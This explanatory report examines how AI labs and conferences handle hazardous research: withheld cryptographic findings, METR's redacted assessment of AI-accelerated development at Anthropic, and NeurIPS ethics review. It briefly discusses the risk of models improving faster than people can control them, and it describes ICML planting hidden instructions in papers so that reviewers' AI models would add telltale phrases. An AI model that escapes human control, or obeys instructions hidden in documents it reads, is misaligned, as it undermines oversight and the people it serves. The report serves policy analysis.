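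Anthropic's other main result that day was much harder to check. It was a faster attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. The attack needs far too much data to carry out, so nobody can check it by running it. Claude took about a week to find it, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A computer-checked proof can help, but Green cautions that a human expert often still has to confirm that the theorem proved is the intended one. A company that keeps such a result secret loses the help of most of the people qualified to find a mistake in it.

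HAWK was an easy case for publication. Nobody was using it yet, so the remedy was to repair it or not adopt it. Anthropic noted in the same post that researchers should consider what to do if a model broke a system already in use, a question it had to answer within five months.

### The weaknesses nobody has named

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of discovery, and they restricted access to the findings. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Outsiders can check the findings only if the companies or the government give them access. There is an application process for the restricted data behind Science's toxin paper,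 but the companies announced none for independent cryptographers.

The case for secrecy is much stronger here than it was for GPT-2. Attackers could immediately use a published attack against a system in use, whereas defenders can protect themselves without seeing it, by moving to NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies have brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. Replacing cryptography across the internet will be slow, but secrecy hinders defenders less here than it would have with bird flu, where health agencies had a use for the details.

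Secrecy still has drawbacks. An organisation that cannot replace all its systems at once does not know which to replace first. The public also cannot judge how serious the problem is, and the official warnings did not make it clear. On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), reported no immediate and widespread threat, but in its own notice that day the NSA called the threat to systems that guard sensitive data significant. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

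The two companies found weaknesses separately, which makes their claims more credible and suggests that others could find weaknesses too. The companies did not say whether they had found the same ones. Anthropic and OpenAI warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The secrecy can allow more time for the move to new standards, but nobody can say how much.

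### A report with most of its best evidence removed

In the third case of 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can test and control them. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

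In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

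The published evidence makes a weaker case. The main measurement, an index that combines benchmark scores, gives an acceleration of 1.9 times. Other analyses of the same data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. A reader could accept all of these results and still doubt the headline figure. METR also saw unpublished evidence but cannot share it.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

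Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, shows why outside access matters even when the public sees little of the evidence. In the public version, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, which had read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that.

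### Safety or commercial advantage?

Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. Secrecy alone doesn't reveal the motive, because a company protecting the public and a company protecting its lead may hide exactly the same document. One rough test is whether the company loses anything by keeping the secret. With the December findings, the companies gave up the scientific credit that full papers would have earned, which makes the safety explanation easier to believe, although they still advertised their models' capabilities in the announcement.

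The METR redactions do not pass this test. A company would not want to speed up its rivals whether it was worried about a reckless race or trying to win it. Anthropic openly gives a commercial reason. When Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to ask about the redactions, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the material was "highly commercially sensitive" and refused to supply it. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

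Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that a committee could still read it in private. His request is a good way to separate the two motives, because a parliamentary committee does not build AI models. If Anthropic's only concern is that competitors will learn something, a secure reading room should largely address it. The company could still reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, as OpenAI found with its partners in 2019.

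More broadly, the laboratories answer that outside evaluators can stand in for the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives evaluators deep access, in METR's case close to an employee's, and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

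This arrangement is better than a company's unsupported word, and METR used it to correct the impression that Anthropic's August report had given. But it differs from peer review in that journal reviewers, who also work in confidence, judge evidence that is normally published with the paper, so later readers can catch what the reviewers missed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Researchers do not yet have settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so evaluators have to work out what counts as good evidence rather than check a company against an agreed standard. Other researchers can help with that only if they can see the evidence.

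## Conferences: the Partnership on AI's advice and ethics review at NeurIPS

AI companies can post what they like on their own websites, but a paper they send to a conference goes to reviewers who work elsewhere. In 2020 NeurIPS began using that review to look for possible harm. It required every author to write an impact statement on the possible social effects of their research, good and bad. The call for papers also warned that the conference might reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", as quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*.

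In 2020, technical reviewers could flag a paper, but only the thirteen flagged papers with strong technical reviews went on to ethics advisers. According to the organisers' own account, quoted on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021), they rejected four of these for ethical reasons and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing risks more clearly or removing a problematic dataset. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), a study of 231 impact statements from 2021, dates the power to reject a paper on ethical grounds alone to that year, but the 2020 organisers had already claimed and used it.

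*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed researchers about the new requirement to write broader impact statements. Of those who had submitted a paper, more than 75% believed that reviewers ignored the statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. These impressions do not show what reviewers did, but they matter because an author who expects nobody to read a statement has little reason to write a careful one.

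### The rules since 2021

In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and social impact, with examples of possible harms. Authors must still complete a checklist, but they no longer have to write a separate impact section and can discuss harms anywhere in the paper. The 2020 statement did not count towards the page limit, but a discussion in the main text now does, so authors who openly discuss harms there have less space for results.

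Any technical reviewer or area chair can flag a possible breach of the conference's Code of Ethics. The paper then goes to ethics reviewers, who read up to five papers each. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) asked them to decide whether the concern was valid, look for other concerns and judge whether the authors had done enough to reduce the risk. They can recommend changes, such as a fuller discussion, another dataset or limits on who gets the code. The authors can reply, and the technical reviewers and area chair take the comments into account.

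NeurIPS has changed who can reject a paper on ethical grounds. Its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) gave that power to the area chairs alone, while the 2026 handbook gives it to the program chairs, who run the whole review, and only in extreme cases. NeurIPS (2026) adds that when it rejected papers this way, it gave their authors substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Authors whose papers are accepted decide whether to make their ethics reviews public, so outsiders see only a self-selected set.

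The Code asks authors to consider foreseeable misuse that could injure or kill people. It also bars research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. That ban would cover few of the papers discussed here, since dual-use research nearly always has another primary goal.

### Many flags and few rejections

| Year | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | Known outcomes on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
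| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 sent to ethics advisers | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | No count |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | No count |
| 2025 | 21,575 | No count | No count |

The counts for 2022 to 2024 include a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, but those for 2021 and 2025 do not. In 2021 the organisers began sending every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including papers heading for rejection, so the jump after 2020 is not evidence that research became more dangerous. The share of papers flagged then rose from 2.9% in 2021 to 3.8% in 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023) and 5.5% in 2024 (NeurIPS, 2024).

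Rejections are rare partly because the organisers wanted them to be. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, call the reviews "educational, not prohibitive". They rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds, because its authors could not realistically have made the required changes in time. Recommendations to reject are also rare at ACL, a large conference on language technology. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) lists 391 flagged papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review and four were recommended for rejection.

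Many of the flags were mistaken. Two ethics reviewers read 202 of the papers flagged at NeurIPS in 2021. Both found no ethical issue in about 35% of them, and they disagreed on another 26%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers only for presenting results badly. The next year, in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of 419 flagged main-track papers, after checking by hand the 115 for which reviewers had not specified the kind of problem.

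Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. Late in the 2021 review, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found overlooked papers on surveillance and on generating faces and voices, as well as papers using datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

An experiment that year suggests how unreliable the flags were. NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper (23 × 22 / 882 ≈ 0.6), so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but when one flagged a paper, the other did so only about one time in seven.

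### What the Partnership on AI recommended

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) appeared in May 2021, between the first NeurIPS ethics review and the second. It made six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report what their paper contributes and why they did the work, its possible consequences, and how much computing power they used.
2. Researchers should make talking about consequences a normal part of their work.
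3. Research leaders should review consequences earlier, starting when a team is forming its ideas.
4. Research leaders should commend people who point out possible harms.
5. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers assess how well authors discuss consequences.
6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate process for judging the risks themselves and deciding what to do about them.

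The request for computing figures is partly a security measure, because it shows what someone else would need to train a similar model.

The Partnership wanted peer reviewers to assess a paper's discussion of consequences for breadth, depth and relevance, much as they assess its discussion of earlier literature. It wanted a separate group, drawn from several disciplines, to decide whether a paper was too risky to publish in full, partly because the two judgements need different expertise.

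The other reason was that authors would hide risks if disclosing them could get the paper rejected. Suppose two teams submit nearly the same method for imitating voices. One spends a page on how fraudsters might use it, and the other writes that it foresees no misuse. A conference that judged danger by what authors disclosed would reject the careful team's paper and accept the other. The Partnership therefore warned against relying only on the authors' account of the risks.

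NeurIPS has adopted part of this advice. It has separate ethics reviewers and tells technical reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harms. But ethics reviewers usually see a paper only after a technical reviewer or area chair has flagged it, so people chosen for their technical expertise still make the first judgement of danger.

The Partnership also listed ways its advice could do harm. Researchers might believe a review had covered every risk when it had missed a serious one, especially if they treated it as a single test to pass. The Partnership thought this false sense of security could be more dangerous than having no review. Authors might understate their contribution, because the Partnership expected more discussion from more important papers. Companies might write at length about minor risks to draw attention away from their main business. A published list of misuses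 could also guide someone who wanted to cause harm, so the Partnership suggested conferences could require the discussion for review and redact parts of it before publication.

The extra work would fall on reviewers who already had too much to do, and slow or unexplained decisions could make researchers resent the process. The Partnership also worried about discouraging basic research that has no obvious social benefit.

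### Giving danger a score

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which drew on workshops held jointly with the Partnership, proposed a more mechanical method. A conference would list specific risks and weight each by how bad its consequences could be. Each reviewer would score the relevant risks from 0 to 5 for likelihood, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. The conference would average the reviewers' totals. A paper whose average was above a set threshold could face rejection, further review by outside experts or stricter conditions for publication.

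This has advantages over a single box to tick, because reviewers have to consider particular dangers and low-risk papers pass without much delay. But the averaging is a serious weakness. For example, if help with a biological weapon has a weight of 10 and only one of three reviewers knows any biology, that reviewer might score the likelihood at 4 and the others at 0, giving an average weighted score of about 13. If all three reviewers of another paper score the likelihood of biased hiring at 3, and that risk has a weight of 5, the paper averages 15 and ranks as more dangerous.

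At NeurIPS in 2021, 97% of the flagged papers had only one reviewer who raised the concern. To catch these lone warnings, a conference could use the highest total instead of the average, but it would then have to deal with more false alarms.

The Institute also considered whether strict rules would push risky work into a "black market", but thought this unlikely because researchers need respected journals and conferences to advance their careers. This argument is less persuasive for company researchers, since OpenAI could release GPT-2 and get worldwide attention without waiting for a conference.

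### Too late for a preprint

The main ethics review period at NeurIPS 2026 ran from 6 to 20 July, and emergency reviews could continue until 13 August. A preprint posted on 29 May, when technical reviewers began reading, would have been public for more than five weeks before the ethics reviewers started.

Preprint servers work much faster. *Preprinting Microbiology* (Schloss, 2017) reported that the servers bioRxiv and PeerJ PrePrints, which did a basic screening for offensive or nonscientific content, usually made a paper public in about 24 hours. Schloss urged servers to adopt clear policies on dual-use research, as microbiology journals had. A server can adopt such a policy, but it cannot consult several specialists about a difficult case within a day, so it would have to hold back the few papers that worried its staff and accept that their authors might post them elsewhere.

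An ethics review in July can still improve the final version or persuade authors not to release code they have kept private, but it can do little about a method that the preprint already explains in full.

### Who would recognise the danger?

Of the 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, 92 had expertise in discrimination, bias and fairness. Only 34 had expertise in privacy and security, and the form's example for that category was consent. The form had no category for biology or weapons. By 2024 the list of risks included safety and security, and the guidelines mentioned autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes, but still not biological misuse.

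Conference reviewers are probably better at recognising security hazards than biological ones, because attacking AI systems is itself a branch of machine learning. Bengio and colleagues report that one of the common problems in 2021 was that some authors had attacked systems in public use without adequately telling those responsible before publication. Reviewers of a protein-design paper may understand the model well without knowing which proteins are toxic or what DNA suppliers screen for. Similarly, few editors of life-science journals had experience of biosecurity.

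Anonymity can make the problem worse because, as Chakravorti and colleagues point out, hiding authors' names and sponsors can make ethically conflicted research look benign. The Partnership's remedy was a database of experts from several fields whom conferences could call on. That would help with papers that someone had already flagged, but a technical reviewer would still have to notice that a paper needed a biologist's review.

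### Twenty thousand papers

Submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled between 2020 and 2025. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) says that growth on this scale makes it more likely that inexperienced people handle a paper. Even experienced reviewers struggle with topics so new that few people know them well. Other conferences are under similar pressure. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, by the forum user root (2025), gives a figure of 19,797 submissions for ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference.

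Some reviewers now have AI models do their reviewing. Chakravorti and colleagues cite an estimate that between 6.5% and 17% of reviews at prominent language-technology conferences in 2023–24 contained machine-written text, even where the rules forbade it. In March 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML caught 506 reviewers breaking a ban on using AI, by hiding instructions in papers that made a model put telltale phrases in its review. ICML rejected about 500 papers linked to those reviewers. A reviewer who has not read a paper properly is unlikely to notice that it is dangerous. Pasting a confidential paper into an outside service also spreads its contents further, which a hazard review should avoid.

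If hazardous submissions are rare, most of the papers that reviewers flag can be harmless. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of 20,000 submissions are hazardous, and that reviewers flag 70% of the hazardous papers and 1% of the harmless ones. They would flag 7 hazardous papers and about 200 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 30 would be correct. They would also miss 3 hazardous papers.

NeurIPS has enough ethics reviewers to handle that many flags. NeurIPS (2025) lists 641, and 83 would be enough if two read each flagged paper and each reviewer took five papers. Recognising the seven real hazards among the flagged papers is harder. If the ethics reviewers also had a 70% chance of recognising each one, the whole process would miss about five of the original ten.

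Even the first 70% may be too high. If technical reviewers noticed hazards at the rate that one committee in the 2021 experiment flagged papers the other had flagged, they would catch one or two of the ten. The real rate is probably higher, because many of the 2021 flags were mistaken and a blatant danger should be easier to spot. Nobody has tested how often conference reviewers notice a truly hazardous paper, but organisers could do so by giving volunteers a set of old papers that includes a few known to be hazardous.

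Automatic searches could help catch papers that reviewers overlook. Bengio and colleagues recommended running them early in the review, after their own late search turned up such papers. A keyword search works well for withdrawn datasets because they have names. It would work less well for a new kind of hazard that nobody has thought to include in the search terms.

### Changing what researchers do beforehand

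Supporters of ethics review can reply that it is worthwhile even if it does not catch dangerous papers. Researchers want conference papers because these lead to jobs, grants and prestige. If they know reviewers will ask about misuse, they may think about it while they can still change the project.

In 2021, authors responded to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews, and some significantly improved their papers. All eight papers with ethical conditions were eventually accepted. But the changes came after submission and mostly concerned problems such as bias, consent and poor documentation, so they provide little evidence of whether authors would give up a dangerous result.

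The share of dataset papers that reviewers flagged fell from 25% to 11% in 2023. The organisers found this encouraging too, because they believed it showed that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Reviewers may instead have become more selective about what they flagged, and the overall rate of flagging rose again the following year.

The most relevant evidence comes from Luccioni and colleagues, who report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford started major ethics reviews of their own and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. An employer or university can review research before there is a preprint. However, Luccioni and colleagues ran the NeurIPS process themselves, and they do not say whether any of the three institutions has stopped or changed a hazardous project as a result.
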